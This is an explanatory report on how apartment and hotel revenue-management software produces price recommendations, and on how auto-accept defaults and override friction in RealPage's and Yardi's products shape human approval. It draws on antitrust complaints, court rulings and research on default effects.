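# Auto-accept defaults and override friction in revenue-management software

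## How pricing software produces a price and where a person approves it

Revenue management is the practice of changing the price of a limited stock as demand for it rises and falls. It suits businesses such as hotels and apartment landlords, which can't recover the income lost while a room or apartment sits empty. Airlines adopted the method first, and American apartment companies followed in the early 2000s, according to RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022). Software now calculates a proposed price, called the recommendation, and a person working for the hotel or landlord typically accepts it, changes it or keeps the old price.

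Suppose a hotel has ten rooms left for a Saturday three weeks away, and the software forecasts that it will sell all ten at $100, nine at $120 or six at $150. Those prices would bring in $1,000, $1,080 and $900, so the software recommends $120, even though one room will probably stay empty. The next recommendation will be higher if five guests book within two days, much faster than forecast, and lower if nobody books. RealPage, the largest vendor of this software to American landlords, calls the aim "revenue optimization" and distinguishes it from charging the highest possible rent, since a vacant apartment earns nothing.

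Real systems do this for many prices at once. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels of about 50 rooms each, most of them at resorts. Their software recommends a separate price for every combination of room and arrival date, using bookings so far, weather, local events, public holidays, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices. The data contain almost six million daily observations over about 14 months, or roughly 1,500 prices per hotel per day. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from the University of Salzburg, one author's institution, attributes the managers' difficulty in adjusting prices to this volume.

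Apartment software sets fewer prices, for longer commitments. Dorn's *Daylight*, a user guide updated in June 2026, describes the daily cycle of the pricing tool of that name. Each morning the tool pulls data from the landlord's property management system, which records leases, vacancies and tenants who have given notice. It estimates how likely each apartment is to lease at various prices, by default over the next 84 days. It counts a share of the leases about to expire as future supply, because some of those tenants will leave. It then tests several prices and picks the one with the highest projected revenue over twelve months. Other products use simpler rules. Yardi's *How Revenue IQ Apartment Unit Pricing Works* (2024) describes software that recommends a change only when most of four supply and demand trends point the same way, and that has recommended no change about 72% of the time.

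### Who can decide what

The property manager works at the building and usually reads the recommendations first. The landlord sets permissions that determine how much the manager can decide. In Daylight, an on-site manager can be a "submitter", who proposes prices but can approve only price cuts smaller than a preset threshold. An "approver" confirms or modifies the submitter's proposals and controls the settings.

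Property managers report to a regional manager, who supervises several buildings. The Department of Justice's antitrust complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that disputes over a price go to the regional manager. The owner may be a separate company that has hired the manager. Owners rarely look at a single day's rent, but their strategy matters more than any one approval, because an owner who wants to fill the building quickly will get lower recommendations than one who tolerates vacancies to get higher rents. Some large landlords also employ their own revenue managers. AvalonBay's job posting *Pricing and Revenue Manager* is for someone to help set pricing strategy and lead review calls for regional portfolios.

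The software vendor may also employ a pricing advisor. RealPage's *Revenue Mgmt Advisor I*, a 2026 job posting, lists among the duties reviewing recommendations "with or on the customers behalf to ensure customer adoption". The advisor also talks with site, regional and asset managers, helps tune the settings and reports on "adoption behavior". A Yardi brochure offers a dedicated specialist who will "focus on your pricing so you can focus on your business". An advisor may have little formal power, but one who reviews prices on the customer's behalf does part of the checking that the customer's own approval is meant to provide.

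In a family-run hotel, one person may fill nearly all of these roles. Larger hotels have a revenue manager who works between the software, the hotel's operator and its owner. McGoldrick's *Optimized to Fail* summarises research by Breffni Noone and Sherri Kimes, based on 22 interviews and 194 surveys across the hotel industry. They found that revenue managers now spend much of their effort reconciling what owners and operators want, without authority to match that responsibility.

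### One recommendation on its way to a published rent

If the morning's calculation proposes raising the rent on a one-bedroom apartment from $2,000 to $2,050, that number has already passed through guardrails. These are rules set in advance that limit a price or how much it can change, such as a minimum, a maximum, or a largest permitted move per day or week. In Daylight, the landlord sets them. A vendor can also build its own into the calculation. The Department of Justice describes one in RealPage's software that kept recommended rents from falling below the lowest rent in a comparison group of nearby properties. A reviewer who sees only the final figure may not know whether a forecast or a rule produced it, so it matters who wrote the guardrail and where in the process it applies.

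The reviewer then sees the recommendation on a screen. The dashboard in the hotel study shows the recommended price beside the current one, and Daylight also shows the factors behind each recommendation. The designer chooses which numbers appear and in what order. A number on the screen can pull the reviewer's own estimate towards it even when the reviewer is free to ignore it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

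The default is what the system does if the user takes no action or changes no setting. In Daylight's basic arrangement, "Nothing pushes until approved", so the rent stays at $2,000 until the property manager approves a change. The landlord can instead switch on auto-accept, which automatically applies recommendations that fall within set limits. With a daily limit of 3%, the increase to $2,050 (2.5%) would go through, but Daylight would hold an increase to $2,100 (5%) for a person to review. Some systems offer partial auto-accept, which would raise the rent to $2,060, the most the limit allows. Dorn's guide suggests approving rates one to three times a week, although recommendations change daily, so the default determines the rent on most days.

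A manager who does act can accept the recommendation, set another price (an override), or keep yesterday's price. Keeping yesterday's price also rejects the recommendation, though it can look like inaction on the screen. The designer decides how much work each choice takes. Friction is the time, effort or social pressure that a design adds to one choice and not to another. In the hotel software, a single click accepts a set of recommendations, while setting prices freely means opening other screens and typing in each price. A required written explanation is also friction, as is the prospect of a call from a supervisor.

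Once an approver confirms the rent, Daylight immediately sends it to the property management system, which passes it to the landlord's website and to listing sites on a schedule. Renters then see a grid of prices that vary with move-in date and lease length. An override on one apartment applies to the best-priced lease term, and the software scales the rest of the grid to match.

The vendor may review the landlord's pricing decision afterwards. Daylight keeps a history of recommended and implemented prices, and an advisor can raise the differences on a call. The usual summary figure is the acceptance rate, the share of final prices that count as following the recommendation. This rate depends heavily on how close a price must be to count. According to the Justice Department, RealPage counts a price within 1% of the recommendation as accepted, and by that definition landlords accepted 40–50%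 of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. More than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation. RealPage tells the public to expect landlords to follow 80–95% of recommendations but doesn't state how close a price must be, so its public figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the others.

Neither the narrow band nor the wide one measures influence accurately. In the example, a manager who allowed only $30 of the $50 increase would set $2,030, which is within 1% of the recommendation and counts as an acceptance. A manager who refused the whole increase would still be within 2.5%. The spread, which is the difference between the recommended and final prices, gives more information than a yes-or-no count, but it too must be compared with the size of the change the software proposed.

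### Nominal approval and meaningful review

In all of these systems somebody can reject a price, which is nominal approval. Review is meaningful only if that person has the time, information and authority to change a price, would notice a bad one, and does change it.

Garcia and colleagues say that the software in the hotels they studied holds "real authority", a term from the economics of organisations. The manager keeps the right to set prices, but checking them takes the manager effort and takes the software almost none. On average, recommendations changed about every seven days and actual prices about every 35 days. When managers changed a price that had matched the previous recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly in about 85% of cases. Across all the data, the average hotel copied the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

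The copying rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. People who call for human oversight have roughly the opposite in mind. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), for instance, advises that revenue managers review prices before they take effect, "especially for large changes", and adds automatic stops for prices far outside historical norms. Garcia and colleagues explain that attention takes effort, so a busy manager turns to a price only once the gap has grown large, and then takes the quickest way to close it.

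Revenue managers elsewhere in the industry are also short of time. The *Benchmarking Study* (2021) by ZS, a consulting firm, and HSMAI, a hotel trade association, found that revenue managers spent 13% of their week updating the many systems they use and 5% in revenue strategy meetings.

A person on site knows things the model does not. RealPage's own examples are road construction, apartments that are not ready to let, and a new building going up across the street. After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, displaced households pushed up demand, and many landlords chose to cap rents. A model based only on supply and demand would provide no basis for those caps. But Garcia and colleagues estimate that the hotel managers they studied rarely used the potentially very precise information they had about the right price.

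An approval log does not show how carefully a manager reviewed the prices, because a manager who checks every price and finds it sound leaves the same record as one who clicks through without reading. RealPage warns landlords that if they never depart from the recommendations, they may not be using the software well. The warning is sensible, but it would not apply to a landlord who made a few careless overrides.

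### The dispute over overrides

Vendors and much of the hotel industry think people override too much. ZS and HSMAI found in their survey that hotels overrode 39% of recommendations on average, and they blamed both the systems and the managers. Hospitality Upgrade's *Please Please Get Us Some Automation* gives the same average, with a range of 10% to 63% among brands and management companies, and argues that heavy overriding degrades the software over time. HSMAI's *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024), which includes a survey of 172 hotel revenue managers, names anchoring and overconfidence as the main biases.

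The same association's training course, *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (HSMAI, 2025), teaches that it is better to correct the system's input data than to change the price it recommends. In one exercise, the software recommends $215 for a holiday weekend. The hotel sold out at $249 the year before, and the manager sets the price at $245. Last year's price is evidence of demand, but it could also be an anchor, and a single override is seldom enough to tell which way it influenced the manager.

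Some academic work takes a similar view. *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's study of clearance markdowns at the fashion retailer Zara, treats users' distrust of such tools, and their resulting attachment to the status quo, as a major obstacle to making the tools work. Garcia and colleagues estimate that, compared with never changing a price, letting the software set every price would cut losses from mispricing by 4 to 36%, while the managers' actual practice cut them by 1 to 2%. Most of the gain from full automation would come from changing prices more often, so the estimate reflects prices that managers never got round to changing more than prices they overrode.

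Critics of apartment software say that the approval is a formality. The Justice Department alleges that many landlords "effectively agree to outsource their pricing function" through auto-accept and similar settings. It quotes a RealPage client who complained that the design was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" take the recommendation. The law firm Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed for renters, alleges that landlords can reject a price only "through an onerous process". The vendors deny that they have taken over the decision. RealPage's *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations* says that "Customers always have the final say", and Yardi writes that apartment communities have "full and independent control" of their settings and prices.

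These positions conflict less than they seem to. A design could make it tiresome to reject a price, and the few rejections users made anyway could still be mistakes. The two sides also count different losses. When vendors say that an override made a price worse, they generally mean that it cost the hotel or landlord revenue. The antitrust complaints are about what renters pay, and a rent below the recommendation can benefit the tenant even if the owner loses revenue.

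## How RealPage and Yardi built the approval step

Most of what the public knows about RealPage's approval step comes from the amended antitrust complaint that the Department of Justice and ten states filed against the company and six landlords in January 2025. The complaint quotes internal guidance, training sessions and client messages, so it describes the screens and the staff in much more detail than RealPage's marketing does. However, the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote. RealPage has admitted no wrongdoing and says publicly that its customers always have the final say. The department proposed a settlement with the company in November 2025, before any trial had tested the allegations.

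Other suits against RealPage continue. Oregon's justice department announced that a judge had refused to dismiss the state's case (Nguyen, 2026, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move*). In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### The morning review in AIRM and YieldStar

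The complaint describes the approval step in two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and the older YieldStar. They share much of their code, and landlords use them at properties with about three million apartments. RealPage's third product, Lease Rent Options, came from another company and works differently.

Every night the software calculates a recommended rent for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments such as a building's one-bedroom units. By 9:30 a.m. the property manager has to accept each new-lease or renewal recommendation, override it, or keep the previous day's rent.

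Accepting recommendations takes less work than rejecting them. A manager can accept several or all of them at once, but has to reject them one by one and give "specific business commentary" for each rejection.

According to the complaint, managers using AIRM and YieldStar must justify keeping yesterday's rent with the same commentary required to set a new one. In Daylight's basic arrangement, a manager who doubts a change can leave it unapproved, and the old rent stays in place.

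RealPage tells managers that the commentary must be based on something the model can't account for, such as construction nearby or renovations in the building. A preference for another price isn't enough. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an override is most useful when the manager knows something that isn't in the data, and a written reason helps the vendor find out what the model is missing. But the rule doesn't clearly allow an override by a manager who thinks the model is wrong about something it does account for, for example by treating one busy week as a lasting rise in demand, or by a manager who wants to spare a good tenant a large increase at renewal.

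The manager knows that the rejection and the explanation will go to a RealPage pricing advisor. Within an hour of the manager's review, the advisor accepts the prices the two agree on. If the advisor disagrees with a rejection or the reason for it, the dispute goes to the landlord's regional manager, typically the property manager's supervisor. Some landlords have their own revenue managers, whom RealPage has trained and certified, and at those companies the rejection may go to them instead.

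The complaint emphasizes disagreements about direction, as when the model recommends an increase and the property manager wants a cut. In a training session for a client, a RealPage manager said that the advisor would then "stop the process and reach out to our partners", meaning the property manager's superiors. The trainer called this part of a system of "checks and balances". The client agreed that it was valuable because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion.

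That concern is reasonable for an owner. A nervous manager with a few empty apartments may cut rents further than necessary, and a second opinion could prevent it. The regional manager also works for the landlord, so RealPage's claim that customers have the final say is formally correct even when an advisor objects. But the complaint describes no similar check on a manager who accepts a recommendation too readily. A manager who is unsure about a price can avoid further discussion by accepting it, but may have to defend a rejection to a superior the same morning.

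It is harder to tell how much this deterred managers, because the complaint gives neither the time a rejection took nor the share of rejections that reached a regional manager. It does describe one manager who did more than click through. In September 2021, a property manager at Cortland, a landlord in the case, called two competitors and obtained their prices for two- and three-bedroom apartments before deciding how to act on YieldStar's recommendations. The department objects to that kind of checking as well, because competitors were exchanging prices.

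### From the approved price to the tenant's rent

The manager approves a price for the floor plan, and the software then uses it to calculate the rent for each combination of apartment, move-in date and lease length. It adjusts for features such as a view or a washer and dryer, for how long the apartment has been vacant, and for when the lease would end.

The end-date adjustment is meant to keep too many leases from expiring at the same time. If a building will have many apartments available in twelve months, the software raises the price of a twelve-month lease relative to leases of eleven or thirteen months. According to the complaint, this adjustment can only raise prices, so a lease that would end in a month with few expirations gets no discount.

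Landlords can turn on a setting called "market seasonality", which RealPage strongly recommends. The software's rent adjustment then also uses nonpublic data on when competitors' apartments will become available, whether or not the manager accepted the floor-plan recommendation. A landlord could therefore override every recommendation and still charge rents that depended partly on competitors' data.

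The department raises this as a point about competition, but it also limits how much control the approval step gives managers. A manager who rejects a $50 increase for one-bedroom apartments has controlled only the starting figure. The rent on a particular twelve-month lease may still rise through a calculation the manager was not asked to approve. An acceptance rate based only on floor-plan prices will not include that increase.

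### What auto-accept does with the recommendation

AIRM and YieldStar both offer auto-accept, with default limits of 3% for a daily change and 8% for a weekly change. The landlord can change these limits or turn auto-accept off.

The default limits determine how far auto-accept can go once it is on, but not whether new clients start with it on. The complaint addresses that only indirectly, by quoting RealPage's guidance for setting up new clients: "AUTO ACCEPT should be confirmed as 'on' with parameters in place". So whatever the software's original setting, RealPage's staff were supposed to make sure that clients began with auto-accept on. The company also trained its advisors to persuade clients to widen the limits later.

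On a rent of $2,000, the default limits would allow an increase of $60 on the first day. If the software kept recommending the largest increase allowed, the rent would be about $2,122 after the second day. On the third day the weekly limit would hold it at $2,160, assuming that the week's change is measured from the original $2,000. If this were repeated each week, the rent would reach about $2,721 after four weeks without any single change large enough to require a person's approval. The model would recommend this only if demand were extraordinary, but it would be possible because the two limits restrict how fast a rent changes without capping the rent itself.

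Auto-accept does not apply to a recommendation that exceeds the limit unless the landlord has turned on partial auto-accept. In the complaint's example of the partial setting, the daily limit is 4% and the software recommends a 5% increase, so the rent rises by 4%. The rent on a $2,000 apartment would rise to $2,080 instead of the recommended $2,100.

The loss of the review matters more than the $20. A landlord might choose a 4% limit expecting a person to review anything larger, since an unusually large change is one of the better signs that something is wrong with the data or the forecast. With partial auto-accept on, most of the change takes effect anyway. If the model still recommends $2,100 the next morning, the remaining increase is less than 1%, so it goes through as well. The full increase is then in place a day later, without anyone having reviewed it.

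Landlords adapted these settings. In January 2018, Greystar's director of revenue management told her counterpart at Willow Bridge, a competitor, about Greystar's standard auto-accept settings, including the daily and weekly limits and the days of the week on which Greystar used the function. A company that uses auto-accept only on certain days may have a person review prices on the other days, so a building with auto-accept "on" can still have a person setting prices part of the time.

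The department argues that a landlord who enables auto-accept "functionally delegates pricing authority to RealPage" within the limits. That seems a fair description of what happens on any given day. It less clearly describes a landlord who deliberately chose narrow limits and checks the results, and the complaint doesn't show how many landlords did both.

### How often landlords followed the recommendations

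The average acceptance rate for new leases was only 40–50% by RealPage's own measure, which allows a difference of 1% from the recommendation, according to the Justice Department. That is lower than we would expect if easy acceptance, the commentary rule and auto-accept together made adoption nearly automatic. Nearly 60% of final floor-plan prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

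On average, at least half of new-lease prices differed from the recommendation by more than 1%, which is more than $20 a month on a recommended rent of $2,000. This suggests that landlords as a whole did not adopt recommendations almost automatically.

Early press reports gave a much higher figure, up to 90%. Because that is a maximum, it could be accurate for some landlords, particularly those who used auto-accept with wide limits, and still be far above the average. The reports may also have used a looser definition of acceptance, since close to 90% of prices were within 5% of the recommendation. Whatever the explanation, 90% is not a reliable measure of how often landlords normally accepted a recommendation.

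The department argues that RealPage's definition understates the software's influence. The definition leaves out landlords who accepted only part of a recommended change, later adjustments to individual apartments, and the way accepted recommendations add up over time. For example, a manager who accepts five increases and rejects the sixth still charges a rent that the first five recommendations produced.

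The 5% band has the opposite weakness. It includes even complete refusals when the proposed change was small, and every recommendation that could pass the default daily limit of 3% proposes a change that small.

These figures combine prices that a person approved with prices that went through by auto-accept. An average of 45% could come from landlords who all follow the software a little less than half the time, or from one group that accepts nearly everything automatically and another that rejects most recommendations. In the second case, the settings would matter far more than the morning review. The department's claim that "a significant number of landlords" have in effect outsourced their pricing fits the average only if other landlords depart from the recommendations quite often.

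### Does a Yardi rate wait for approval?

The evidence on Yardi's Revenue IQ, called RENTmaximizer until about March 2021, is thinner. It comes mostly from the company's marketing and public statements, one landlord's manual, and two lawsuits. Renters filed *Duffy v. Yardi* in federal court in Washington State in September 2023 and *Mach v. Yardi* in California state court in February 2024.

These documents do not make clear whether a new rate takes effect by itself or waits for someone to approve it. In its 2024 explanation of the product, Yardi writes that the software generates a rate for every apartment each day and "will recommend" increases or decreases. "Recommend" suggests that a person decides. But in a statement about the *Duffy* suit, Yardi (2023) wrote that Revenue IQ "regularly adjusts prices upward and downward", which sounds more like software that changes the rent itself.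 Yardi also denied in that statement that the software "mandates" anything.

Both descriptions could be accurate if each customer chooses how rates take effect. Yardi says clients can set and readjust more than 200 configurations. Its product page, *Revenue IQ*, advertises "access to settings that drive your pricing", and a brochure calls the product a "configurable system" (Yardi, 2021). However, neither the 2023 statement nor the 2024 explanation specifies whether any setting posts rates automatically, or what the software does if the customer doesn't change it.

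The renters in *Duffy* allege that users can adopt the recommended rent automatically and that Yardi encourages them to. One of the landlords they sued, a Western Washington company called Pillar in the court papers, denied this in R.D. Merrill Real Estate Holdings' *Defendant Pillar's Answer to Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025), on the basis that it lacked the knowledge to form a belief about the allegation. Defendants use this formula routinely, and Pillar gave the same response to dozens of statements about Yardi, so the denial is not much use as evidence of how the software works.

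The law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy alleges more broadly in the *Mach* complaint that landlords adopt the software's prices "without modification in the course of leasing". It cites a manual from the landlord Towne Properties, in which a leasing agent enters a move-in date and lease length and the system fills in the "best price". This shows that the agent doesn't type in the rate, but someone at the landlord's head office could still have approved it earlier in the day.

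The missing detail changes what any adoption figure means. Suppose a landlord never looks at the recommendations. If rates wait for approval, the old rent stays in place and matches the recommendation about 72% of the time, because Yardi's software recommends no change that often. If rates post automatically, the rent always matches. Either figure would look like a high acceptance rate, even though the landlord reviewed nothing.

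### Who may override a Yardi rate

The *Mach* complaint describes a leasing process that gives on-site staff no control over the rent. An agent may show a prospective tenant around the building, but then directs them to apply through an online portal, typically Yardi's RentCafe, where the tenant chooses from a grid of prices. In the example from the Towne Properties manual, the monthly rent ranges from $1,063 to $1,160 depending on the move-in date and the length of the lease, and the agent can't change these prices. According to the manual, the screen for concessions, such as a free month, "will always be empty".

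The manual states that "property pricing is controlled by Revenue Management". The renters' lawyers take "Revenue Management" to mean the software, but a landlord might also use that name for its own pricing department. The sentence would then mean only that leasing agents should leave prices to that department. One landlord's instructions to its agents can't show that the landlord itself was unable to reject a rate.

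The complaint also alleges that Yardi requires each landlord to restrict overrides to a senior executive, director or manager, whom the landlord selects in consultation with Yardi. That person must record who requested the override, when and why, and the software won't let the user continue until all three fields are filled in.

Filling in three fields is a fairly small burden, and a landlord might want the same record anyway. The larger obstacle in this account is that an on-site manager who thinks a rent is wrong has to persuade a senior colleague to act. The complaint's conclusion that landlords "could not, and do not, approve an override" is exaggerated, since two paragraphs later it calls overrides possible but "exceedingly rare" and describes a report that lists them. It gives no count of overrides, so "exceedingly rare" is the lawyers' description.

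Yardi says its customers fully control their settings and prices. This contradicts the allegation that Yardi imposes a permission structure, but not the allegation that some landlords lock out their on-site staff, since a customer with full control could choose to do so.

### What Yardi's staff do afterwards

Yardi and the renters agree that customers can get help from a revenue manager, a Yardi employee whose role is similar to that of RealPage's pricing advisor. The *Duffy* complaint, as R.D. Merrill Real Estate Holdings reproduces it, quotes a 2023 presentation that offered a prospective client a "dedicated, experienced revenue manager" and included the promise "you manage your business; we manage pricing". The two sides disagree about what these employees do when a landlord departs from the recommendations.

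According to the *Mach* complaint, revenue managers hold weekly calls with their landlords to discuss whether rents are high enough. The software records each requested override in an "exceptions report". If the report shows repeated overrides, the revenue manager uses it on the call to explain how much income the landlord lost because of them. The complaint compares the report to a "nanny cam".

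Comments from Yardi's own customers support some of this. In a 2018 interview, an executive at one California landlord listed the weekly phone call among his favourite things about the product. In a 2015 press release, Adam Goldfarb, a vice president at the property manager Manco Abbott, praised the revenue manager as someone who could "dig deeper to support our pricing" when staff or owners questioned a rate. Both were evidently pleased with the service, and neither described pressure. But Goldfarb's remark suggests that when people at the company doubted a price, the revenue manager's usual job was to defend it.

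Whether revenue managers went beyond this is still in dispute. Monterose (2026) reported in *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* that the *Duffy* renters were asking the court to make Yardi disclose more about how its employees allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents.

### What the courts have established about Revenue IQ

Yardi won the *Mach* case in October 2025, in an order attached to Yardi's *[Proposed] Final Judgment*. The two sides had agreed to limit the first phase of evidence-gathering to whether and how the software used some customers' pricing data to produce recommendations for others. Yardi handed over the source code. On that evidence, Judge Michael Markman found that Revenue IQ can't use the data one landlord enters to recommend a rent to another.

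According to the order, a landlord who wants the recommendation to reflect nearby rents typically selects three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment. Yardi's employees gather some of those rents by calling the buildings and pretending to be prospective tenants. An optional rule also predicts how many apartments will be available in 30 days by applying nationwide trends to the landlord's own data.

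These findings concern how the software calculates a recommendation. The order doesn't address whether the resulting rate posts automatically, who can override it or what Yardi's employees say on their calls. Those matters were outside the agreed subject. Yardi (2025) called the decision "a sweeping vindication of Revenue IQ". The decision ended the case and resolved the central allegation about confidential data, but a buyer can't learn from it how the approval step works.

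In *Duffy*, how landlords used the approval step could matter more. In its *Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington accepted the renters' allegations as true to decide whether the case could proceed, including the allegation that landlords mostly followed Yardi's prices. The court added that the defendants might later show that they had ignored the recommendations so often that concerted action was unlikely. Override records would be the obvious evidence.

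In October 2026 the same court largely denied Yardi's request to win without a trial and allowed the renters to seek evidence from the landlords, Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports. The ruling doesn't establish that the software posts rates automatically or that Yardi obstructs overrides, so it is consistent with the California court's finding about the source code. The landlords are the most likely to have the settings, permission lists and override logs that would show how the approval worked.

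### The two designs side by side

The table compares the two approval steps. The RealPage entries are allegations from the Department of Justice's complaint. The Yardi entries marked as alleged come from the *Mach* complaint.

| | RealPage (AIRM and YieldStar) | Yardi (Revenue IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily recommendation | One rent per floor plan, from which the software calculates apartment prices | One rent per apartment |
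| If nobody acts | With auto-accept on, changes within 3% a day and 8% a week take effect by default | Unclear |
| Who can reject | The property manager, with disputes going to the regional manager | A senior person at the landlord (alleged); Yardi says customers control their pricing |
| Work to reject | One floor plan at a time, with a written business reason | Who, when and why, in three compulsory fields (alleged) |
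| Vendor follow-up | Advisor reviews rejections the same morning | Revenue manager raises repeated overrides on a weekly call (alleged) |
| Adoption | 40–50% of new-lease prices within 1% of the recommendation | No figure; overrides "exceedingly rare" (alleged) |

In both accounts, rejecting a price takes extra work, while accepting one requires no explanation. RealPage's design has the property manager make that decision every morning, whereas Yardi's, if the allegations are accurate, leaves it to someone senior outside the building. If a broken lift is driving away prospective tenants, a manager using AIRM can reject the day's increase, give the lift as the reason and expect the advisor to regard it as valid. At a landlord with the alleged Yardi permissions, the manager first has to reach the senior person, who will have more authority to stand by an override but will know less about the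 building.

The two vendors also review overrides at different times. RealPage's advisor can hold up a disputed price while a superior considers it, so even a single rejection may have consequences that morning. The alleged Yardi report matters mainly when overrides accumulate. A landlord could make an occasional exception without much discussion, but one that regularly preferred lower rents would have to explain its decisions every week. Such a report can be useful if it also shows which overrides turned out well, but the complaint describes only a discussion of what they cost.

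The products also differ in how easily a reviewer can check a recommendation. AIRM and YieldStar select the comparison properties, though the client can view the list and ask RealPage to add or remove some. Revenue IQ's users choose their own. A manager who picked the three buildings behind a recommendation can check the rents on their websites. A RealPage client can't do the same with the confidential lease data that the department says RealPage used.

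The evidence is stronger for RealPage, because the government's complaint quotes the company's own instructions and gives figures for several years of prices. For Yardi, even the default is uncertain. A landlord considering Revenue IQ should ask Yardi whether a recommended rent change takes effect the next day if nobody logs in.

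## Choosing what happens when nobody acts

If nobody reviews a recommendation, the software has to either publish it or let it lapse and keep the old price. Suppose a manager receives 100 recommendations and opens 30, accepting 24 and rejecting 6. If inaction means acceptance, 94 new prices take effect, the 24 she accepted plus the 70 she never opened. If inaction means rejection, only the 24 take effect, even though she made the same decisions.

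The difference of 70 is the number of recommendations she didn't open. If a manager opens a share *o* of the recommendations and rejects a share *r* of those, then 1 − *or* take effect when inaction means acceptance, and *o*(1 − *r*) when it means rejection. The difference is 1 − *o*, which doesn't depend on the rejection rate. A manager who opened as many but rejected half of them would have an acceptance rate of 85% or 15%, still 70 points apart. An acceptance rate of 94% or 24% is therefore poor evidence of whether a manager agrees with the software or distrusts it.

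The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the 6 prices she rejected really were bad, and the 70 unopened recommendations contain the same proportion of bad ones as those she opened. Publishing all 70 would put 14 bad prices and 56 good ones into effect, so it is better than letting them lapse unless a bad price does more than four times as much harm as missing a good one. If only 5% of recommendations were bad, that threshold would be 19 times. Managers probably open the odd-looking recommendations first, which would leave fewer bad ones among the rest and strengthen the case for publishing. But a few very bad prices could outweigh dozens of small improvements.

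### Why people stay with a default

The default probably affects what the manager thinks of the 30 recommendations she opens, although the example assumes it doesn't. Departing from a default takes effort, even if only a few clicks. People tend to read a default as advice, so a hotel manager may assume that the vendor wouldn't publish prices automatically unless it were safe. The default also gives people a reference point. If a room is already on sale at $120, going back to $110 feels like giving up $10, but if it is on sale at $110, raising it to $120 feels like risking an empty room.

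Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us* summarises the best-known experiment on defaults, which Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new US state and had to accept or change their status as organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Everyone had to consider the question, so the default must have changed what people chose, and not just what happened to those who ignored it. However, people made one imaginary choice, whereas a revenue manager makes similar decisions every week and can see how the rooms sell.

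*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Columbia Business School, where the team worked, translates this into 27% for choices between two options. That is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing the same option.

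The results behind this average varied widely. White et al. (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that many of the pooled studies found no effect or a negative one. In the meta-analysis, I², the share of variation between studies' results that chance does not explain, was 98%.

White's team thought that time pressure might account for some of it. They ran four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and pooled the results with four pilot studies. The default had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and *The Limits of Defaults* reports that its advantage was "trivial or nonexistent" when they had longer. Hotel managers are usually closer to the hurried group. A hotel in Garcia and colleagues' study has about 1,500 daily prices, so a manager who spent an hour a day on them would have 2.4 seconds for each. White's experiments didn't involve pricing, but they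 suggest that the same default could strongly affect a busy manager and barely affect one with ten prices to check.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. It also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

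Two replies used other statistical methods to correct for publication bias and found average effects of −0.01 and 0.04. One was titled "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias".

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalyses the same data and argues that the near-zero averages depend on the assumption, in the replies' models, that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, and most are small. A bell curve that fits many small positive effects is centred near zero, so the models imply that there were about as many negative effects, which researchers left unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired.

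That is a good objection to the headline of "no evidence". The alternative averages in the reanalysis, which range from 0.26 to 0.44 under the replies' own models, are less helpful to a designer because they cover only effects in the predicted direction. Someone choosing a default doesn't know in advance whether it will work as predicted.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different interventions is meaningless. One result in the collection came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when served larger portions. The effect was 3.08 standard deviations, largely because everyone who finished the dish got the same maximum score. We can learn very little about a pricing screen from an average that includes this result.

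The dispute has limited consequences for pricing software. Szászi and colleagues, who wrote the reply with the −0.01 estimate, named defaults as an exception to their scepticism about nudges. More importantly, the gap between 94% and 24% comes from recommendations left unopened and doesn't depend on psychology. If the acceptance default also halved the manager's rejections, from 20% to 10% of those she opened, the share of recommendations taking effect would rise only from 94% to 97%. The psychological effect would matter more for a manager who opened 90% of recommendations, because halving her rejections would raise the share from 82% to 91%.

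### What hotel managers did when inaction kept the old price

The best field evidence comes from Garcia and colleagues' study of nine hotels, published in *Management Science* in January 2026. At these hotels, a recommendation lapsed unless the manager acted. The researchers limited their main analysis to the roughly two million observations in which the hotel's price initially matched the recommendation, so any later gap had to come from something that happened after that point.

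The chance that a manager would set a new price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't changed since their last update, and over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. Even then, the old price usually stayed in place that day. Managers responded almost equally to increases and decreases, with each 1% change in either direction raising the daily chance of an update by about 16%. If they had been using inaction to resist price cuts, for example, they would have responded more to increases. The similar responses suggest that they mostly hadn't got round to updating the price.

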